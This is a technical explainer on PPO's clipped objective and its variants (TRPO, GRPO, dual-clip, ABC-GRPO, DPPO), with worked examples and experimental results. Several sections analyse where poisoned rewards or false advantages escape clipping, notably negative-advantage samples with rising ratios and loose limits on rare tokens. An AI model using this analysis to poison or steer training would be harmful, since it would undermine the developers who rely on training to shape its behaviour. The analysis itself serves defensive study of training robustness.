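# PPO's clipped objective: how it limits policy updates, and when poisoned training signals get past it

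## Policy gradients and why an update needs a limit

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a program by trial and error using a numerical score for what the program does. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It is now also used to train large language models, where *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant algorithm. PPO differs from earlier methods of its kind in its clipped objective, a training target that stops giving credit once the program has moved a set distance from the version that collected the data. The designers added this rule to keep training stable, but it also hinders anyone who corrupts the scores or the data, though how much depends on what exactly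 it limits.

### Policies, advantages and the policy gradient

A policy is the program being trained, and in every state it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a walking robot, the state is the position and velocity of its joints, and the action is a set of torques. The environment returns rewards for actions, and the goal of training is to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

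The advantage of an action is how much more total reward it brings than the policy's average in that state. The true advantages are unknown, so training estimates them, typically with a second network (the value function, or critic) that predicts the total reward from the state alone. The estimate is roughly the reward that followed minus the reward the critic predicted. Subtracting the prediction is meant to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) proves that subtracting such a prediction leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

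The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ so that actions with positive advantage become likelier and actions with negative advantage become rarer. Over a batch of samples it is the average

$$\hat g = \text{average of } \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A$$

where π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s* and Â is the estimated advantage.

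A policy gradient gives the direction of an update, but the size of the step has to be set separately. For example, suppose a policy has one state, two actions (left and right) and one parameter θ, with the probability of left equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 both actions have probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for left and 0 for right, so the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Raising θ raises the log-probability of left at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of right at the same rate. A sample of left therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the gradient, and a sample of right contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 0.25 and the probability of left to about 0.56. With a learning rate of 20, the same gradient raises θ to 5 and the probability of left to 0.993.

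### What one batch can support

In the toy problem a huge step does no harm, because left really is better and there is only one state. Real batches are noisy and cover only what the old policy (the fixed copy that collected them) happened to do.

Suppose the old policy picks some action 1% of the time in a given state. Among 1,000 samples from that state, about ten include the action. Estimating how well a policy that picks it 90% of the time would do requires giving each of those ten samples a weight of 90, so a single lucky reward can swing the result. A new policy can also reach states that the old one never did. For example, a robot that starts leaning further forward gets into positions for which the batch has no samples.

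Collecting data is often the slow part of training, so taking many gradient steps on each batch can save time. The first step is sound because the policy is still the one that collected the data. By the hundredth, the policy may be rather different, while the samples and advantage estimates still describe the old one. If an action got a lucky reward, every further pass over the batch also makes that action more likely, whereas a fresh batch would probably have corrected the mistake. Schulman and colleagues report that taking many plain policy gradient steps on the same data often leads to "destructively large policy updates". Small learning rates only partly help. As Lehmann points out, even a small change in the parameters can change the policy a great deal, and very cautious steps waste data.

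### The probability ratio and the surrogate objective

To use old samples for a changed policy, one reweights them. The weight is the probability ratio

$$r(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

which starts at 1 for every sample and moves as the policy changes. An action that the current policy picks twice as often as the old one did has a ratio of 2. The surrogate objective is the average over the batch of ratio times advantage, r(θ)Â.

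In the toy problem, after the small step, left has a ratio of 1.12 and right has 0.88. The two actions are equally common in the batch, so the surrogate is (1.12 × 0.5 − 0.88 × 0.5)/2 = 0.06, which is exactly the true gain in average reward. With many states the match is no longer exact, because the surrogate adjusts for the new policy's action probabilities in each state but still weights the states by how often the old policy visits them. It has the same value and slope as true performance at the old policy, but can differ from it at any other policy.

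An exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the actions in a sequence, but for long sequences the product has too much variance to be practical. For example, a hundred actions with a ratio of 1.05 each give a weight of about 131. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives this variance as the reason for using the per-token surrogate in language-model training instead.

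The surrogate objective doesn't limit how far an update can move the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested it without a limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39, lowered by one task (a running robot called half-cheetah) on which training left the policy far worse than random. Penalties on the size of the change raised the average to between 0.62 and 0.74, and clipping raised it to between 0.70 and 0.82. Three runs per task are weak evidence that clipping is better than the penalties, but the gap between having some limit and having none is unlikely to be due to chance.

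### Two ways to measure how far a policy has moved

A limit on change needs a measure of change. Total variation is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between them:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)| \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

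If the old policy splits evenly between left and right, the two measures come out as follows, with the old policy as *p*:

| New policy (left / right) | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.499 | 2.8 |
| 0.999999 / 0.000001 | 0.499999 | 6.2 |

Total variation barely changes between the last two rows because hardly any probability moves. KL divergence more than doubles because an action that the old policy took half the time becomes another thousand times less likely under the new policy. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping the old and new policies in the second row lowers it from 0.51 to 0.37.

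Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of total variation by half the KL divergence, so a cap on KL divergence also caps total variation.

### TRPO: a bound, then a constraint

Two years before PPO, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far one can trust the surrogate. Their result is that a new policy's true performance falls short of the surrogate's prediction by at most a penalty, and that this penalty is proportional to the largest KL divergence between old and new policy in any state:

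$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here J is expected discounted reward, L is the old policy's J plus the gain that the surrogate predicts over a whole run, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage.

The proof pairs up the random choices of the two policies. If their total variation distance is at most α in every state, they can be paired so that both policies pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one, so errors arise only from the second departure on. The probability of two departures is on the order of α², and Pinsker's inequality (or the slightly weaker version in the paper) bounds α² in terms of the KL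 divergence. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which starts from the same bound for language models, notes that the guarantee also holds with the KL divergence taken in the other direction.

At the old policy, the right-hand side equals the old policy's own performance, so maximising it can't produce a worse policy, at least with exact advantages. But C is so large that only tiny steps are possible. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so even a KL divergence of 0.01 adds a penalty hundreds of times that advantage.

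TRPO, the practical algorithm in the same paper, replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over the states in the batch, at or below a small number δ. The policies that satisfy this constraint make up the trust region. TRPO uses the average instead of the maximum because a separate constraint for every state would be unworkable. The robot experiments used a δ of 0.01, which in the two-action example would let the probability of left rise from 0.5 to about 0.57. With these substitutions, TRPO no longer has the strict guarantee of improvement, although *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a worst-case limit on how much performance can drop under the averaged constraint.

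To enforce the constraint, TRPO needs the curvature of the KL divergence as well as a gradient. This curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of parameters. Even for the paper's small Atari network, which has 33,500 parameters, the matrix has over a billion entries. TRPO avoids writing it out by finding the step direction with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. It then shortens the step until the constraint holds and the surrogate has improved.

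Schulman and colleagues called TRPO's update "only slightly more expensive" than computing the gradient, for networks of that size. Qi and colleagues, writing about language models, call it difficult to scale. The 2017 PPO paper's main objections to TRPO are its complexity and its incompatibility with dropout (random noise inside the network) and with policies that share parameters with their critic.

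### One policy update in PPO

PPO needs only ordinary gradients. It drops the constraint and edits the surrogate, so that a sample earns no further credit once its ratio has gone too far in the favoured direction. One policy update then goes like this:

1. Several copies of the old policy act in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The program stores each state, action and reward, along with the probability that the old policy gave the action.
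2. The critic's predictions and the stored rewards yield an advantage estimate for every sample. In the basic algorithm these estimates stay fixed until the next batch.
3. The optimiser goes through the batch in small random portions (minibatches) and takes one gradient step on each. A full pass is an epoch, and PPO makes several. With 2,048 samples, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, that comes to 320 gradient steps on the same data. The critic trains alongside.
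4. The current policy becomes the old policy, every ratio goes back to 1, and collection starts again.

At the first of those 320 gradient steps, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, and clipping can restrain the policy only at later gradient steps. Step 4 then moves the point from which PPO measures change to where the update ended, so any limit applies to one policy update at a time.

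### Language models and GRPO

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. There is usually a single reward for the whole response, from a checker or a model of human preferences, and no discounting. Qi and colleagues rederive the TRPO bound for this setting. With T the length of the response, the penalty becomes 2T(T − 1) times the largest absolute reward times the square of the largest total variation in any state. For rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 1,000 tokens and a largest total variation of only 0.001, the penalty is about 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, because performance cannot change by more than 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes the classical bounds for the same reason and derives others that grow more slowly with length.

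Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. If all eight are correct, or none, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute no gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. The standard version also adds a penalty to the loss for KL divergence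 from a fixed reference model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping rule, so Qi and colleagues count it as a variant of PPO.

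## The clipping rule and what it does to each sample

In the surrogate objective, each sample contributes its probability ratio times its advantage. PPO works out a second version of this product, with the ratio held inside the clip range, and uses whichever of the two is smaller:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \text{average of } \min\big(r\hat A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

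The clip function leaves a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest, a ratio of 1.3 becomes 1.2 and a ratio of 0.7 becomes 0.8.

The formula is easier to read with positive and negative advantages written separately, as in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), a paper on GRPO:

$$\text{term} = \begin{cases}\hat A\,\min(r,\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } \hat A>0\\ \hat A\,\max(r,\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } \hat A<0\end{cases}$$

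Only the upper limit can affect a sample with a positive advantage, and only the lower limit can affect one with a negative advantage.

### An on/off switch

The old policy's probability is a constant, so the gradient of the ratio is r times the gradient of log π. Wherever a sample's term is r·Â, its gradient is therefore the ordinary policy gradient contribution multiplied by r. Wherever the limit applies, the term is a constant and the gradient is zero. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, write this as a single expression with a factor *m* that is either 1 or 0:

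$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}} = \text{average of } m\; r\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The factor is 0 when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε. Otherwise it is 1. For ε = 0.2 this gives six regions:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | r·Â, gradient on | r·Â, gradient on | 1.2·Â, gradient off |
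| Negative advantage | 0.8·Â, gradient off | r·Â, gradient on | r·Â, gradient on |

For a sample with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped product is 1.3 and the clipped product is 1.2. The objective takes the smaller, 1.2, which doesn't change if the ratio moves a little, so the sample has no gradient. At a ratio of 0.7, the products are 0.7 and 0.8. The objective takes the unclipped 0.7, so the sample still pushes the action's probability up, with a weight of 0.7.

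With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped product is −0.7 and the clipped product is −0.8. The objective uses the smaller, −0.8, which is constant, so the sample contributes no gradient. At a ratio of 5, the products are −5 and −1.2, so the objective uses −5, and the sample pushes the action's probability down with a weight of 5.

A sample's gradient becomes zero only after its ratio has crossed the limit, and nothing in the clipping rule brings the ratio back. In the toy problem with two actions and a learning rate of 1, the first gradient step raises the probability of left from 0.5 to 0.56, a ratio of 1.12. The second raises it to 0.62, a ratio of 1.24, and the ratio for right falls to 0.76. Both ratios are now past their limits, so every gradient is zero. The probability of left stays at 0.62 for the rest of the policy update, slightly above 0.6, where its ratio reached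 the limit.

With a learning rate of 20, the first gradient step, which clipping never affects, raises the probability of left to 0.993. After that, all the gradients are zero again, so the policy stays there.

Hsu and colleagues make the same point about larger problems, that clipping doesn't bound the size of an individual step, and they built an example where this causes damage. The policy chooses a single number, with rewards that peak near −0.9 and are pure noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. The policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve with a trainable centre and width). In their example run, it found the peak and narrowed around it, then drifted away after about ten policy updates. A narrower curve is more sensitive to samples far from its centre, and one such sample can move the policy out of the rewarded interval in a single gradient step. After that, nearly all new data is noise.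 The example is artificial, and Hsu and colleagues explain why the standard robotics benchmarks don't expose the problem. But it shows that one misleading reward can do harm before clipping has set any gradient to zero.

### What one sample can gain

At the start of a policy update, a sample's term in the objective equals its advantage, Â. The term can rise to at most (1 + ε)Â if the advantage is positive, or to (1 − ε)Â, which is closer to zero, if it is negative. In both cases the term can increase by at most ε times the size of the advantage, which is 0.2 when ε = 0.2 and the advantage is +1 or −1.

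This cap grows in proportion to the advantage. A sample with an advantage of 50 can add up to 10 to the objective, as much as fifty samples with an advantage of 1. Until its ratio reaches the limit, it also pulls on the parameters fifty times as hard as one of those samples. Someone who can inflate a sample's reward can therefore inflate its influence. Inflating the reward doesn't change the ratio at which the gradient turns off, which is 1.2 whether the advantage is 1 or 50. Large false rewards mostly help an attacker by outweighing samples that pull the shared parameters in other directions, or by making a single gradient step overshoot.

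GRPO limits how much a large reward can inflate an advantage because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight responses, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, however large the raw reward.

A sample's term in the objective can fall much further than it can rise. If an action with an advantage of +1 becomes extremely rare, its term falls from 1 to nearly 0, a drop about five times the largest possible increase. With a negative advantage, the term can fall even further, because the ratio can rise far above 1.

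This imbalance explains why the clipped objective can fall even though no single term falls after reaching its limit. Schulman and colleagues plotted the objective along the direction of the first policy update for a simulated hopping robot. It peaked at the updated policy, at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old one. Beyond that point, samples whose probabilities had moved in the favoured direction could raise the objective little further, while those that had moved the wrong way kept lowering it.

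### Why PPO takes the minimum

Schulman and colleagues take the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, rather than just multiplying the clipped ratio by the advantage, so that the clipped objective never exceeds the surrogate. PPO then counts a change in the ratio in full when it makes the objective worse and ignores it only when it would make the objective better. The clipped objective is a lower bound on the surrogate but not on the policy's true performance, so TRPO's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

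The minimum also lets a sample correct its probability ratio after it has moved the wrong way, as Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*. This can happen because all the samples share one network, so gradient steps that suit most of them can be wrong for others. Suppose an action with an advantage of +1 has dropped to a ratio of 0.7 for this reason. With the minimum, its term is 0.7 and its gradient pushes the probability back up. Without the minimum, its term is the clipped value of 0.8, which is constant, so the sample contributes no gradient to correct the drop.

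Wang and colleagues tested this by removing only the minimum. The resulting algorithm, which they call PPO-direct, failed on all six simulated robotics tasks they ran, with ten random seeds per task. Another algorithm, which uses KL divergence instead of the ratio to decide when to clip, also failed on all six when they removed its minimum. They also found that far fewer samples ended up past a limit on the wrong side when the minimum was in place.

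When some of the rewards are false, both clean and poisoned samples exert this restoring pull. If poisoned samples make a good action less likely, clean samples that favour the action keep their gradients and push its probability back up. A poisoned sample also keeps its gradient while clean samples are moving the policy against it. Clipping removes a sample's gradient once the policy has moved past the clipping limit in the direction the sample's advantage favours, whether that advantage is true or false.

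### How much clipping helps

In their comparison on seven robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues tried several settings of each method:

| Objective | Setting | Average normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | best of four strengths | 0.72 |

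The adaptive penalty grows or shrinks after each policy update to steer the KL divergence towards a target. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty, but raising ε to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12, which put clipping below both the best fixed penalty and the best adaptive one. The table therefore supports ε = 0.2 on these tasks more than it supports clipping in general.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that the limit matters, because they ran ten seeds per task instead of three. They widened ε to 0.6 in one version of PPO and removed clipping in another. Both versions failed on all the tasks, and their rewards swung widely during training.

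*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. It compares GRPO with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which has no clipping. Only REINFORCE collapsed. The experiments left out the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that penalty can't explain the difference.

In PPO's gradient, the ratio multiplies each sample's contribution and determines when that contribution stops. The same paper also separates these two effects. A version that kept the on/off rule but did not multiply by the ratio performed almost identically to GRPO with the same ε of 0.2, so in those experiments, at least, the stability came from the on/off rule.

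### Negative advantage and a rising ratio

In the table of regions, clipping does not limit the gradient for a sample with a negative advantage and a ratio r above 1. The action did worse than average, but the current policy makes it more likely than the old policy did. The gradient pushes the probability back down, which is the right direction if the advantage is correct, but it is weighted by r, which can be very large.

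The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the action's probability under the old policy, because the new probability can't exceed 1. An action that the old policy took half the time can reach a ratio of at most 2, while a token with an old probability of one in ten thousand could reach 10,000. Language models choose from large vocabularies and sometimes sample rare tokens, so their ratios can become far more extreme than those of a policy with a handful of actions. For continuous actions, the ratio compares probability densities, which have no upper limit.

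When the advantage is positive and the ratio is falling, the gradient is also on, but its weight shrinks with the ratio. If a good action has dropped to a tenth of its old probability, the gradient that would restore it has a weight of only 0.1. The objective therefore corrects a bad action that has become common much more strongly than a good action that has become rare.

The clipped objective leaves training exposed to false negative advantages. Suppose clean samples are making a useful action more likely, but a poisoned sample gives that action a negative advantage. As the ratio rises, the poisoned sample's weight rises with it, and the clipped objective does not limit that weight. If the false advantage were positive instead, the sample would lose its gradient at a ratio of 1.2.

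### Dual-clip PPO

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this region while training a program to play one-on-one matches of the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their system collected data on thousands of processors, and the samples came from various versions of the policy, some of them quite different from the current one. Ratios could therefore be huge. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, adds a second limit for negative advantages:

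$$\max\Big(\min\big(r\hat A,\;\text{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A\big),\; c\,\hat A\Big) \qquad \text{for } \hat A<0$$

They set c to 3, so for an advantage of −1, the term falls as the ratio rises, reaches −3 at a ratio of 3, and stays there at higher ratios.

A flat term has no gradient, so dual-clip removes the sample's contribution to the update entirely instead of reducing it. At a ratio of 2.9 the sample's gradient has a weight of 2.9, and at 3.1 it is zero. If an action did badly and has become more than three times as likely, only other samples or the next batch can then make it less likely. Dual-clip limits how much one sample can affect the update, but gives up some of the correction that the minimum provides.

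The program beat five professional players in best-of-five matches, losing one game in total, and won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches. Those results are weak evidence of dual-clip's effect, because Ye and colleagues never ran the system without the second limit. They did test the contribution of several other components, such as the network's memory and a filter that rules out pointless actions.

The same fix has since appeared in language-model training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained on computers around the world, adds an upper bound on the ratio for negative advantages and identifies the lack of one as a major cause of instability.

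### ABC-GRPO

In *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, Liu and Chen (2026) argue that the gap harms GRPO more than PPO. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a sound reasoning step gets a negative advantage whenever the final answer is wrong. This happens less often in PPO, which uses a critic to estimate each token's advantage separately.

ABC-GRPO divides the samples into four groups, by the sign of the advantage and by whether the ratio is above or below 1, and sets a limit for each group. It clips the ratio and then multiplies it by the advantage, without taking a minimum. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5, the term is −5 in GRPO, −3 in dual-clip with c = 3, and −1.2 in ABC-GRPO. Only the GRPO term has a nonzero gradient there.

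Liu and Chen trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested them on 100 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The table gives the larger model's average accuracy and the percentage of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts, both averaged over three competitions. DAPO is a GRPO variant that raises the upper limit on the probability ratio to 1.28 for positive advantages and leaves the ratio without an upper limit for negative ones.

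| Method | Highest ratio with a gradient when the advantage is negative | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 17.3 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | no limit | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| Dual-clip | 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| DAPO | no limit | 36.5 | 69.5 |
| GRPO with only this limit added | 1.2 | 37.7 | 67.2 |
| ABC-GRPO | 1.2 | 38.3 | 70.3 |

GRPO doubled average accuracy but solved slightly fewer distinct problems than the untrained model, a sign that it had settled on a narrower set of approaches. Adding only the limit for negative advantages recovered most of ABC-GRPO's gain, while adding only the floor for positive advantages lowered average accuracy to 32.6. ABC-GRPO also kept the model's token choices much more varied. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, was 0.39, compared with 0.036 for GRPO.

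Liu and Chen attribute the collapse in entropy to rare, extreme samples. During training, only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40, and they argue that a few samples that extreme are enough to cause the collapse. They conclude that having a limit matters more than its exact value.

Liu and Chen's own results fit this explanation poorly. A limit of 3 would also stop a token with a ratio of 40, yet dual-clip had the same average accuracy as GRPO. When they loosened ABC-GRPO's limit from 1.2 to 1.3, accuracy fell to 33.7 and entropy to 0.045, which erased the entire gain in accuracy. DAPO came within 1.8 points of ABC-GRPO without closing the region, a difference that Liu and Chen say is not statistically significant. They also ran each method with only one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The experiments show that a limit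 of 1.2 worked well in this setting, but they don't establish that extreme ratios were the problem.

Liu and Chen set all four limits to the same ε of 0.2, which makes ABC-GRPO's term the same formula as PPO-direct, the version without the minimum that failed on every one of Wang and colleagues' robotics tasks. The outcomes likely differ because samples leave the clip range far more often in those robotics tasks than in Liu and Chen's runs. If hardly any samples leave the range, losing the gradient that would bring them back does little harm. But that also makes it harder to explain why a limit on so few tokens would raise accuracy by almost four points.

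Another way to deal with this region is to drop the ratio as a multiplier, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* does. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 40 would then have the same weight in the update as any other token, and it would keep its gradient until its ratio fell below 0.8.

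## Why a clipped ratio is not a measure of how much the policy changed

TRPO limits the change in the policy's whole distribution over actions. PPO's clipping rule uses one number per sample, the probability ratio of the action the old policy took. The two are related, but the ratio can stay at 1 while the policy changes a great deal in that state, or triple while the policy hardly changes.

### One action and the whole distribution

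Total variation is half the old policy's average of |ratio − 1|:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_a |\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)| = \tfrac12\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\left|\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}-1\right|$$

The second form comes from factoring the old probability out of each term, which works as long as the old policy gives every action nonzero probability. If the ratio of every action in a state lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the average of |ratio − 1| is at most ε, so total variation is at most ε/2. For ε = 0.2, total variation is at most 0.1 and the KL divergence is at most about 0.02.

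*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) proves a looser limit. Under its Proposition 4.1, total variation is at most the smaller of 1/M₁ − 1 and M₂ − 1 if every ratio in every state lies between M₁ and M₂. For PPO's clip range, this limit is ε, twice the limit from the identity. TRPO's guarantee is based on total variation, so either limit would put PPO inside a kind of trust region.

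Both results assume that the ratio of every action stays in range, but PPO checks only the actions in the batch and doesn't reliably keep even those in range. For a robot with continuous torques, the batch contains at most a handful of actions from any one state. For a language model, two responses rarely share a state after the first few tokens, so the batch usually contains only one of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from each later state.

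Suppose a state has three actions and the old policy sampled the first one:

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (sampled) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4999 | 1.67 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The only ratio PPO computes here is exactly 1, yet the total variation is about 0.2 and the KL divergence is about 1.37, which is 137 times the limit in TRPO's robot experiments. Because all states share one network, gradient steps on samples from other states can cause a change like this. Poisoned samples can also change the probabilities of actions outside the batch, and PPO cannot clip these side effects because it computes no ratios for those actions.

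Wang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the KL divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large while the sampled action's ratio stays within the clip range. The theorem covers Gaussian policies and policies with three or more discrete actions. For discrete actions, the proof keeps the sampled action's ratio within the range and moves all of a second action's probability to other actions. As the second action's new probability goes to zero, the KL divergence goes to infinity.

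For a Gaussian policy, the proof narrows the curve, which raises its peak. Somewhere on its slope, the new curve then has the same density that the old curve had at the sampled action. Shifting the centre to put that point on the sampled action gives a ratio of exactly 1. For example, if the old curve had centre 0 and width 1, and the sampled action was 0, a curve a tenth as wide centred at about 0.21 has the same density there, but the KL divergence between the two curves is about 49.5.

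The theorem shows what clipping permits, and says nothing about how often training produces such changes.

### Rare tokens and common tokens

A ratio measures the relative change in a token's probability, whereas total variation depends on the absolute change. If a token with a positive advantage goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003, its ratio is 3, so PPO turns its gradient off even though its probability has risen by only 0.0002. If a token with a negative advantage falls from 0.9 to 0.75, its ratio is 0.83, so it keeps its gradient even though its probability has changed by 750 times as much. A token with a positive advantage and an old probability above 0.83 can't reach the upper clipping limit of 1.2, so clipping never turns its gradient off.

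Qi and colleagues build their critique of PPO on this mismatch. By the identity above, |ratio − 1| for one sampled action is an estimate of twice the total variation from a single draw. It is right on average but can be very noisy. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, which shares four authors with that paper, gives its variance:

$$\text{Var}\big(|r-1|\big) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} - (2D_{\text{TV}})^2$$

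Because the ratio divides by the old probability, rare tokens can dominate the sum. If one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the others shrink in proportion, the average of |ratio − 1| is about 0.02, but its standard deviation is about 1. Nearly every sample gives about 0.01, and one in ten thousand gives 99. Low-probability tokens aren't negligible in practice. In responses from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.8% of the sampled tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less.

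### Limits that depend on the old probability

Qi and colleagues propose an alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which also either keeps or drops each sample's gradient but uses a different test. It drops the gradient when the sample's ratio has moved in the favoured direction and the estimated divergence between the old and current policy in that state exceeds a threshold δ. As in PPO, a sample whose ratio has moved in the opposite direction always keeps its gradient.

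Computing the exact divergence requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both policies, which takes too much memory to store. The simplest approximation merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single "other" category. Total variation then reduces to the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A more detailed approximation also tracks the 20 most likely tokens. Both approximations can understate the true divergence but never overstate it.

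The simple version with total variation amounts to PPO with a clip range of 1 ± δ/π_old in place of 1 ± ε, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* points out. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, arrive at a different range by starting from KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence is approximately half the old policy's average of (ratio − 1)². Giving every sample the same share of it leads to a range of 1 ± √(δ/π_old), which they use in an algorithm called RIPO. The three rules turn off the gradient of a token with a positive advantage at these probabilities:

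| Old probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | RIPO, δ = 0.02 | DPPO, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.0015 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.93 | never |

The rules are close together for the common token but differ by a factor of more than a thousand for the rarest one, so the measured change in the policy depends heavily on the choice of divergence. Cai and colleagues argue that PPO's tight limit on rare tokens makes a model settle on a few habitual responses, because tokens that are already common can gain much more probability. They report relative improvements of up to 60% over GRPO on one mathematics competition.

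If the rewards are poisoned, however, a loose limit on rare tokens would help the attacker. Within a single policy update, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.01% could reach 20% before DPPO's rule turned off its gradient, whereas PPO's rule would turn it off at 0.012%.

### What the experiments on DPPO support

Qi and colleagues tested whether PPO restricts updates to rare tokens too much. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, then repeated the run without clipping tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster in the second run. In the original run, most of the tokens that GRPO clipped had probabilities below 0.15. Removing both the upper and lower limits for rare tokens worked best. Removing only the upper limit brought little gain, while removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance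 later dropped as the model's token choices became too uniform.

They then compared DPPO with GRPO and with CISPO, a method that never turns gradients off, in five larger setups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and finished higher in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one of them. DPPO also did better when the reward came from a learned model of human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after DPPO.

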